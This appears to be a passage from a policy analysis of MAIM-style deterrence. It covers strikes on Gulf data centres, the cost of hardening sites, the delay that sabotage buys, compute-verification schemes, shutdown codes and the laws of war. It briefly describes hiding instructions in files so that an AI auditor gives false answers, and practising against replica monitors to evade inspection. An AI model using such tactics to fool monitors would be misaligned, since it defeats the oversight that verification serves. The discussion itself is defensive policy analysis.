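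Later strikes added to Bahrain's losses from the 1 March attack. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes one around the start of April. Iranian forces also hit a site at Askar on 18 and 21 July and one at Zallaq on 24 July, according to conflict-monitoring data cited by ICT Business. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said on 21 July that it had "destroyed" Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). European satellite images confirmed damage at both Askar and Zallaq, but do not prove that either site was destroyed.

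The UAE zone is therefore a better guide to what one attack can do, though its repair crews were also working during a war. Its outage of more than six months is consistent with a security chief's estimate, given to Harris and Harris, that a $2 billion American site would need six months to a year to reopen after an attack on one essential part.

The strikes are weaker evidence about a project to train a leading model. The damaged sites were general cloud facilities with no known role in such a project. AWS says that most of its affected customers have resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A bank can do this because it needs only a modest number of ordinary servers, which AWS has in many countries. A developer that lost a giant training site would need tens of thousands of closely connected AI chips, which few other places have. However, a developer can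 pause training for a month without any customer noticing, while a bank can't suspend its services for that long. The politics were also unusual, because Iran was already at war with the United States and attacked sites in small neighbouring states within easy reach, a very different decision from the one China would face about a campus in Texas.

### What it costs to protect a building

Hendrycks and colleagues treat defence as impractical, partly because they estimate that a data centre takes three to five times as long to build underground as on the surface. Larry Hall, whose company sells converted bunkers in Kansas, estimates a smaller difference in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). He says an underground site would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and would cost over $2,000 a square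 foot, about twice as much as a surface building.

If a surface site takes two years to build, an underground one would take six to ten years by Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate and somewhat more than three by Hall's. Hall sells bunkers, which may bias his figures. They also may not apply to a gigawatt campus, because most of his clients want buildings smaller than a city block. Larger caverns need more excavation and support, and they trap far more heat. Still, his experience suggests that building underground does not always take three to five times as long.

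The delay would probably cost more than the digging. If a one-gigawatt site needs four million square feet, putting it underground would add about $4 billion at Hall's prices, roughly a tenth of the $38 billion that Epoch AI assumes for a site of that power. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, estimates that delaying a 100-megawatt site by a year costs over $500 million. If the loss grows in proportion to power, a year's delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $5 billion.

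| Time to build underground | Delay compared with a two-year surface build | Extra construction | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Hall's minimum) | 1 year | $4 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| 6 years (three times as long) | 4 years | $4 billion | $20 billion | $24 billion |
| 10 years (five times as long) | 8 years | $4 billion | $40 billion | $44 billion |

These totals assume that the price of computing stays the same and that the owner earns nothing from the chips during the delay. Both assumptions are doubtful. An owner would normally buy the chips near the end of construction, or use them elsewhere until the cavern was ready, which would reduce the loss. Protection adds about a quarter to the price of the site at Hall's minimum, which a worried government could afford, and more than doubles the price at the top of the range.

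A state in a race would also lose ground to its competitors. The size of the largest site has been doubling every seven months, so a site planned to match the record would be less than a third of the record size if it opened a year late. A government could avoid much of this loss by digging before it needed the space, or by using old mines and bunkers. The cheapest project Hall's firm has priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 a square foot. That is much less than new underground construction costs, but the bunker is far smaller than an AI campus.

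Building a data centre underground would protect its chips better than its service. Power has to come in from outside and heat has to get out, so an attacker could still interrupt the service by damaging equipment on the surface. Repairs would take time, but the owner would keep the computers, which are the most valuable part of the investment. Jones notes that underground sites are also harder to maintain and expand, and few companies are building them. The UAE is now considering underground construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

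Most data centres have fences, guards and cameras, which keep out intruders but do nothing against drones. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a site, as Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. On $38 billion, that would be $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, or less if the percentage applies to the building but not the chips. Such panels might have helped against debris like that in Bahrain, but they would be much less use against a cruise missile.

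Stopping missiles and drones in the air is a job for armed forces. Jesse Marks, in a post that Jones quotes, argues that AI sites are inherently no more vulnerable than oil refineries and desalination plants, which Gulf states have defended for years. He thinks what matters is whether governments extend those defences to data centres or treat them as ordinary commercial property. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can defend such large buildings, though Gulf defences evidently did not stop every drone in March.

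An expert quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asks who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone can take out. That price ratio of four million to one exaggerates the attacker's advantage. One small drone can close part of a campus without destroying $20 billion of equipment, and most drones that cheap could not cross an ocean. A state attacking sites deep inside the United States or China would need more expensive weapons, agents on the ground or access to their networks.

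The strikes have not stopped construction in the Gulf. The developer Khazna said in late summer that the first 200 megawatts of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be ready by the end of the year, and Amazon announced that it would offer up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Fattah and colleagues report that foreign investors are more divided and that some prefer to wait. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware.

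### What a project could save

The weights are the easiest part of a project to save. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than three minutes. A developer in the middle of training also has to save the records that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and these can be several times larger than the weights themselves. If the developer sends a full copy to another region every hour, a strike destroys at most an hour of work.

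AWS customers learned in September that backups kept in the same zone as the originals had been lost with them. Christian points out that customers, not AWS, are responsible for keeping copies far away. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told Jones that copying data to a different region is the cheapest protection, although many owners keep their copies nearby because moving data within a region costs less. A developer also has a security reason to hesitate, because each copy is another place a thief could steal the data from.

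For this reason an attack on a data centre destroys chips and the means of running them, but rarely destroys knowledge. The slow outside connections in Plan A are meant to change this.

Replacing the chips is much harder. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is, and experts told Axios that American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in a war. A developer could keep spare chips in a warehouse, but they would earn nothing and lose value every year as better ones appear. In practice, the replacements would come from other users. A government could order cloud companies to drop their customers and give the machines to the damaged project, which would then resume sooner.

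A developer could instead divide its training among several sites from the start. If one of five equal sites were lost, the other four would take 25 per cent longer to finish the remaining work. However, communication between sites can slow training. Chips ordinarily share their adjustments after every step, and for a trillion-weight model each exchange between sites might involve two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a terabit a second. If a step takes 10 seconds, the sites spend more than half their time waiting. If each site instead trains independently for 100 steps before sharing, they wait 16 seconds for every 1,000 seconds of training, or about 1.6 per cent of the time.

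Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, in 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights, about a hundredth of the size in the example, using machines on three continents. When sites share updates less often, their copies of the model can diverge, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing. In 2026 developers are still building ever larger single campuses, which suggests that they value convenience and speed above protection from attack. A government that expected sabotage could push them to spread training across more sites, but training would be slower and there would be more sites to guard.

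Data centres in orbit would be out of reach of drones and saboteurs on the ground, but they barely exist. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025. Google announced plans the same month to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Colossus 2 has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s, so orbital computing would have to grow enormously to replace even one large site.

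An orbital site would also be large enough for anyone with a good telescope to track. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. If solar panels convert 30 per cent of it, a gigawatt needs about 2.5 square kilometres of panels, plus large radiators, because there is no air or water to take the heat away. Dividing the site among thousands of satellites would make it harder to destroy, but the chips would then have to communicate between satellites. China, Russia and the United States have all tested anti-satellite weapons, so an orbital site might be safe from a small state but still exposed to the rivals that MAIM concerns. An attack would kill nobody on board, which could make it more tempting, though the debris might damage other countries' satellites.

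### How much delay an attack would buy

An attack delays a project for less time when a country is adding chips quickly. Take a country with one unit of compute whose total would normally grow by a factor *g* each year. An attack destroys 90 per cent of it, but factories keep delivering new chips on the old schedule. After *t* years the country has

0.1 + (*gᵗ* − 1).

It is back to one unit when *gᵗ* = 1.9. The table shows *t* for three growth rates, and how far behind its original schedule the country is a year after the attack.

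| Yearly growth in compute | Time to regain the old level | Behind schedule after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11 months | 10 months |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5-fold | 5 months | 1.5 months |

If a country's stock of chips grows fivefold a year, losing nine-tenths of them would leave it only six weeks behind a year later. This assumes that buildings are ready for the new chips, which the Gulf experience makes doubtful, so the real delay would be longer. Still, with growth this fast, a single large attack may achieve less than the damage suggests.

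A more detailed simulation from 2026 gives a similar result for China and the United States. It forecasts each country's compute and adds the effect of better algorithms. It then removes some of the compute and measures how much later the country reaches a level assumed to be enough for superintelligence. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute makes little difference, because the country is forecast to add so much more. Halting chip production has a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if it happens early. Once a country has installed most of the chips it needs, closing the factories no longer delays it much.

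In the simulation, attacks have a large and lasting effect only if they keep destroying new data centres as they open. Even then, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delays it by more than three years. The author suggests treating physical attacks as a delay of one to five years. A government that wanted to prevent superintelligence altogether would have to keep attacking indefinitely, while better algorithms steadily reduced the compute its rival needed.

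The simulation also includes a case in which the victim's government takes over the surviving chips and gives nine-tenths of them to its leading developer. Suppose the country has 100 units of compute and the leading developer has 20 of them, with 37 per cent of those serving customers and the other 12.6 units used for research. An attack then destroys 80 units across the country. If the developer receives nine-tenths of the remaining 20 and uses it all for research, it has 18 units for research, more than before the attack. On these figures, an attacker would have to destroy over 86 per cent of the country's compute to leave the project with fewer chips for research than it started with.

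The example leaves out the time needed to move work between sites, the loss of public services, and how poorly chips scattered around a country would work as a single training cluster. But it points to a real danger for the attacker, because a government that had been content to let companies compete might respond to an attack by creating the single national project its rival feared.

The results depend on forecasts of how fast compute will grow and how far AI research will speed itself up, and either could be wrong. They also assume that the victim keeps paying for new data centres after an attack. The author accepts that private investors and insurers might refuse. Construction continued in the Gulf, which gives the assumption some support, but much of the money there came from governments that had made AI a national priority.

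The United States and China would face different tasks. In the simulation, China has about 9 per cent of the world's compute by the time of an attack, so the United States would have fewer sites to attack, and its forces can reach further. China would need to destroy several dozen targets in the territory of a nuclear power. Attacking the supply of chips as well would harm China's own developers, who depend on many of the same factories. A Chinese attack might therefore leave China further behind, especially if the United States replied in kind.

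A short delay can still matter when two countries are only months apart in AI development, and MAIM's supporters want time to negotiate more than they want permanent destruction. But that time would be hard to use well. The attacked country would have strong reasons to move its work to hidden, guarded sites under military control, and less reason to trust its rival's offers. Researchers hoping to use the delay to make AI safer would probably find it harder to share results across borders.

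The prospect of recovery also makes the threat of an attack less of a deterrent. In the racing game described earlier, a chance of sabotage above 25 per cent deters a state that would be left with nothing after an attack. If the state expects to recover within a year or two and values that outcome at 2.5, the chance has to exceed 67 per cent.

### What is known about cyberattacks

These estimates concern physical attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues would rather states used cyberattacks. There is less evidence about how long a cyberattack would delay a project. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* summarises work by researchers at the University of Maryland and America's Sandia National Laboratories on how two countries might weaken each other's AI. The researchers treat a country's AI capability as the product of its chips, electricity,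 water, data and skilled workers. Each country tries to increase its own supply of these and can try to reduce its rival's, by physical attack or by indirect means such as cyber operations, economic pressure and propaganda.

The researchers estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven large sites in China and the United States. One of them, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws about 751 megawatts. Such figures help to show what a country would lose if an attack disabled a given site, but not how long the loss would last.

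The researchers mapped causes and effects but did not simulate them numerically, and they call their forecasts notional. They assume, for example, that five leading models are needed to reach each new generation of ability, and that chips run 10 per cent below their theoretical speed, which is optimistic for training. They also leave corrupting training data and tampering with the chip supply for later work, although both are among the most discussed forms of covert sabotage.

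Cyberattacks would probably cause shorter delays than drones. If the chips survive, engineers can clean the machines and restart from a saved copy. A successful attack also exposes the weakness it used, and once the victim repairs it, the attacker may not be able to repeat the attack. But an intruder could spoil months of training before anyone noticed, and the developer might not know which saved copies to trust. A cyberattack that damaged equipment, as Stuxnet did in Iran, would require slow repairs like those in the Gulf. Help Net Security adds that cyberattacks leave less evidence of who was responsible, which makes them easier to use and harder to respond to.

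## What openness and exposure cost in secrecy and civilian service

Keeping a data centre open and exposed carries risks even if nobody attacks it. Foreign inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement they are verifying, and banks and hospitals may come to rely on buildings that governments have deliberately left easy to disable.

### What an inspector could learn

Even inspections limited to counting chips would give inspectors information that could help a saboteur. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. The inspectors would learn fairly little from the count, but they would also see where the power enters, how the cooling works and where the guards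 stand.

Finding out what the chips are doing is more intrusive, because inspectors can't forget the code they read. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warn that even a sensor that samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can, under some conditions, pick up the data the chip is processing. Adding up power use across many chips over a longer period is much safer and still gives a good estimate of how much computing took place.

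Armed forces have the most to hide. If they think AI chips are important to their strength, they will not want a rival to know where they all are. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose his security services and so help foreign powers attack him.

Harack and colleagues think the conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst when the information is very sensitive, when the check reveals more than the agreement requires, and when the rival's spies don't already have the information. If Harris and Harris are right that China has already penetrated every leading American developer, Beijing would learn less from inspections than American officials might fear. Inspections would give away more American secrets once the developers had secured their networks.

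In principle, a data centre can be open to inspectors without exposing its model weights to thieves, because inspectors only need to know whether the owner is following the rules. Inspections can even improve security. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a data centre would have to be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection under Plan A. But monitoring equipment gives hackers new ways in, and Harack and colleagues note that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre could currently withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

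### Checking a site without reading its secrets

A United Nations brief (2025) lists what states can verify now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it is used for training. Rules about what a data centre computes are harder to check. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify such rules today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

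One approach is the AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues called speculative in 2025. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a working prototype built at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An AI auditor runs in a sealed part of a processor, where even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its work. It examines the owner's private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most

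40 × 2 = 80 bits.

A two-terabyte set of weights contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so a thief would need 200 billion sessions to extract it through the answers. Small secrets are less safe, because four sessions could in theory reveal a 256-bit encryption key, and a single "true" could confirm that a developer uses a particular training method. Rowstron's design lets the owner refuse further sessions, but a treaty might take away that right.

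Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code did what the paper described. A data centre whose owner was trying to cheat would be a much harder test. The prototype also sends some of the private material to an outside company's AI model, which few governments would allow for military or research secrets. An owner could also hide instructions in its files to make the auditor give a false answer. The system keeps a record that would expose this later, but it can't reliably prevent it.

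Sealed processors also require both governments to trust the company that made them. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that rival states would do so. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system in which neither side has to trust a chip made by the other:

1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the data centre's traffic and compute a short fingerprint of each piece. The rival receives only the fingerprints, from which it cannot reconstruct the traffic. The owner keeps the full records.
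2. The rival later picks some fingerprints at random. The owner must put the matching records into a small, guarded audit room inside the data centre that has no ordinary connection to the outside.
3. Computers in the room check that the records match the fingerprints, repeat the computing to see whether it gives the same result, and test whether the rules allowed it.
4. At least three sets of computers do this work, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. An answer in an agreed format leaves the room only after a comparison of their results, and both governments see it.

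Random checks can catch a large violation even if inspectors look at very little. If they audit a fraction *s* of the records and a violation involves *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

Auditing one record in a thousand gives a 99.3 per cent chance of discovering a secret project that leaves 5,000 forbidden records, but less than a 10 per cent chance if it leaves only 100. Cankaya reasons that a state will not cheat if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, is greater than what it hopes to gain. This deterrent works well against a state seeking an ordinary advantage, but less well if the state expects to gain lasting dominance.

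The equipment need not cost much. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices on a data centre's external lines would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost, and devices on a sample of its internal lines 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $38 billion site, that is under $4 million for the external lines and $76 million to $570 million for the internal ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also proposes a gateway for the external lines, but only as a schematic design so far. Devices on the external lines alone would not be enough, because an owner could carry out a forbidden training run that sends almost nothing out of the building.

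Cankaya calls the full system a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. False alarms are one unsolved problem. The audits would cover millions of pieces of computing a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce at least one false alarm daily. Any alarm could mean a software fault or cheating, and under MAIM a government might treat it as a reason for sabotage. The two sides would need an agreed way to investigate alarms before making accusations.

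The audit room is also the most dangerous place for a leak, since it contains computers built by the rival and fed with the owner's weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter there, a much stricter standard than Rowstron's 80 bits a session. Nuclear arms control offers encouraging precedents: engineers built systems called CIVET and TRIS to analyse radiation from warheads and give inspectors only a non-sensitive result. But warhead inspectors have a narrow question to answer about a physical object, whereas AI developers change their software constantly.

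### Publishing the research instead

Plan A would require developers to publish their training research, which would avoid much of this difficulty by leaving less to steal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that serving customers is different. The plan therefore separates research data centres from customer ones, and would keep the weights secret at both. Research sites would train models and run experiments, and the public could see the code and results. Customer sites would run only approved models, and most users could keep their conversations private.

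To protect the weights, a research site would send out no more than about one megabyte a second, and guards would search people for portable drives. At that rate a two-terabyte model would take

2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 2 million seconds, or 23 days,

to leave if a thief had the whole connection. Alexander's figure of decades is right only if the model is far larger or the thief can use a tiny part of the connection. With 0.3 per cent of it, the theft would take about 21 years. The public would receive a copy of everything that left, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data. The weights would also have to travel from research sites to customer sites by a much faster route, which would need its own protection.

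The AI Futures Project compared publication with two more secretive arrangements, and guessed how much of the progress in algorithms would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Developers publish nearly all research | About 67% |
| Researchers and auditors from both countries work inside a guarded area, and only approved reports come out | About 47% |
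| The same, but the people inside may not leave or communicate | About 14% |

If these guesses are right, publishing the research reveals only 20 percentage points more of it than would leak from a guarded site whose staff go home at night. In exchange, outside scientists could check a developer's safety claims. The project's members admit they are not security experts. Their guesses also leave out when the research would leak, which could matter as much as how much leaks. A rival a few months behind gains more from a method on the day it is discovered than a year later.

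The main objection to publication is that American companies would lose their advantage over Chinese ones, and a covert project would get new methods without doing the research. To address this, Plan A would restrict the discovery of dangerous methods, so that developers have fewer to publish. This depends on regulators recognising a dangerous method before anyone finds it or soon afterwards. If they are late, terrorists and every other government will also be able to read the published method, which MAIM's nonproliferation controls are supposed to prevent.

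Openness could also help people defeat the monitoring system. Cankaya points out that an attacker who knows the design can build a replica and practise in secret until an attack works reliably. Harack and colleagues would still develop the equipment in public, because many independent experts, offered cash prizes, may find flaws that two governments miss. They would keep some tests secret so that a developer could not prepare for them. This division is sensible because an inspector can change a secret test in a day but might need months to replace faulty equipment in hundreds of buildings.

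### Other attackers

Rules agreed between China and the United States would not restrain a country like Iran, which struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf although it was not competing for superintelligence. RUSI suggests that American technology companies were attractive targets partly because they drive the US stock market, so attacks on them could hurt President Trump's economic plans. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later named dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms as targets (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*).

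Anyone who can reach a physical weakness or find a software flaw can exploit it. Terrorists might attack an unprotected cooling plant, and a small state might buy a hacking tool that only a great power could have developed.

A remote site would be beyond the reach of some of these attackers. A data centre in Mongolia, for example, would be out of range for most small states and armed groups. But Russia could reach it easily, and the host government could simply send in police. A remote site may also be far from the air defences that already protect cities and bases.

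Shutdown codes would further narrow the group able to disable a data centre. An owner could put its chips behind thick walls and air defences, and a rival could still switch them off by withholding the encrypted "continue" messages that Forethought describes. Governments could then keep a building vulnerable to one country without leaving it weak against everybody. The codes would also make captured chips useless to terrorists or a hostile host. Harack and colleagues compare such locks to the ones that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

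The rival itself would be an exception. Under Plan A, China would issue the codes for American chips in Mongolia, so it might be able to keep those chips running for its own use if its soldiers captured them intact. A second lock controlled by Washington could prevent this if China could not remove it.

Other attackers might steal the secret key that creates the codes and use it to keep a violator's chips running, or block delivery of the codes and shut down a data centre that had broken no rule. Codes that lasted 30 days would keep chips running despite a cut cable or a hacked government office. But a violator could then keep computing for up to 30 days after its rival stopped sending codes, which on Davidson's figures would be more than enough time for an intelligence explosion by 2033. Codes that lasted an hour would stop a violator quickly enough, but anyone who could block them for an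 hour could interrupt every service on those chips. The faster AI research becomes, the harder it will be to find a safe length of time between these two.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the laws of war, every object is either a military objective, which armed forces may attack, or a civilian object, which they may not, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains. There is no separate category for a building that serves both an army and a bank, though people often call such a building "dual-use". Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object must meet two conditions to be a military objective. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances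 at the time.

A commercial data centre that runs targeting software for an army during a war could meet both conditions. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) and *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), both accept that such a site may be a lawful target. It could stop being one if the army moved its software elsewhere. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing for the armed forces. An attacker can rarely see that from outside. Article 52 also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not making a military contribution.

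Many armed forces treat a whole building as a military objective once part of it qualifies as one. Denmark does so in its 2020 military manual, according to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures*. The Israeli military does too, but it counts damage to civilian objects inside as collateral damage. By the same reasoning, an attacker would have to count damage to a bank's servers in the next room. Article 51 of the protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

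The law is less clear about files than about servers. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether data is an "object". If it is not, an attacker might not have to count the loss of a hospital's records separately from the loss of the machines that held them. This matters because some Amazon customers who had stored data in only one place lost it permanently in the Gulf strikes.

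In practice, states may stretch these rules. In *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin use a dataset of American airstrike reports from Iraq and Syria, along with reporting on the ground, to show that attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses are becoming more common. Khan's summary describes states that justify an attack by a military use "however modest or poorly evidenced". Such claims are especially easy to make about data centres, because a few racks of military computers look like any others and the owner has good reasons not to let anyone check.

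Defenders also have duties under Article 58. To the maximum extent feasible, governments must try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. The Drey Dossier, a newsletter, argues that the United States has done the opposite by running military AI on commercial clouds, but it offers no proof for its claim that the Gulf sites were doing such work. American rules normally require military data to stay inside the United States or on military bases, and legal researchers cited by Georgia Tech knew of no special permission to move it to the Gulf sites. The digital rights group SMEX wants cloud companies and their tenants, as well as governments, to take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets.

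The United States and Iran have signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it does not bind them as a treaty. But many of its targeting rules also apply as customary law, and the US military's manual makes the same distinction between military objectives and civilian objects.

MAIM raises a further legal problem because it would allow an attack in peacetime. The UN Charter generally forbids states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A separate body of law governs the choice of targets, and it binds the aggressor and the victim equally, as Just Security notes in its analysis of the Gulf strikes. A government that bombed a rival's training site would therefore have to justify both the decision to use force and the choice of target.

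The second justification could be hard to establish, because a private company training a general-purpose model, with no military customers, may be contributing nothing to military action. The attacker would then have to argue that the site's "purpose", meaning its intended future use, was military. Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a bid for total dominance is an act of war might support that argument, but the attacker would still need evidence of what the owner intended. The law may therefore give more protection to the research site that MAIM's supporters most want to hold at risk than to an ordinary cloud data centre that runs an army's software.

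### Separating military, research and customer work

If each kind of work had its own data centres, inspectors would see fewer unrelated secrets and an attack would interrupt fewer unrelated services.

| Work | What a rival needs to check | What the owner wants to hide | Who loses service if the site stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training runs and experiments | Weights, and methods unless it publishes them | Mainly researchers |
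| Customer service | That the site runs only approved models | Weights and customers' data | Banks, hospitals, shops and the public |
| Military | Whether the site does forbidden research | Its location and nearly all of its work | Mainly the armed forces |

Separating military from civilian computing would also change which buildings an enemy could lawfully attack. A bank would be safer if no army shared its building, but the military site would become a clearer target. Balents calls mixed sites "a liability rather than an efficiency" for this reason. Separation would protect civilians by removing one legal excuse for striking a purely commercial research site, but this would also weaken the legal case for MAIM's threat.

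The main drawback of separate sites is that more chips sit idle. Suppose a company needs 100,000 H100-equivalents to serve its customers at the busiest hour but only 60,000 on average. In a shared data centre, researchers could use the other 40,000 on average for experiments that can stop when customers return. With separate sites, the company would need another 40,000 chips to do the same amount of research, or 40 per cent more in total. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 and for the cost of a gigawatt imply about $32,000 for each H100-equivalent with its share of the building, so the extra chips would cost roughly $1.3 billion. The extra expense could be smaller, because a large training run cannot easily stop and start, and the company could sell some of the idle time to customers whose work can wait.

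Strict separation also makes a site less useful. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that only run finished models, with data passing through one-way links between sealed sections. Builders could start now with proven technology. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials rather than general use. An ordinary cloud company changes its software too often to accept these limits at every site.

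Plan A would move any AI that does AI research to the research sites. A company could still try to do this research at a customer site by passing it off as ordinary programming, so inspectors would have to check regularly who was using the models and for what. Plan A would keep records of high-risk uses, such as designing chips or studying dangerous diseases, and let most other customers keep their work private.

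Some military computing is already kept separate from civilian systems. The Intercept reports that Microsoft helps to run a cloud for the US military that handles classified data, which the government doesn't want mixed with civilian systems. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing it. But if an agreement exempted military sites altogether, a government could move its forbidden research there.

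To close that gap, Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal each container, and its owner could then move it to a secret place while the monitoring equipment kept reporting on its computing. The armed forces could hide their chips and still show that they were following the rules. A rival could not bomb a container it could not find, so the idea would not suit a version of MAIM that relied on physical strikes. It could work with shutdown codes if the signals carrying them did not reveal the container's location.
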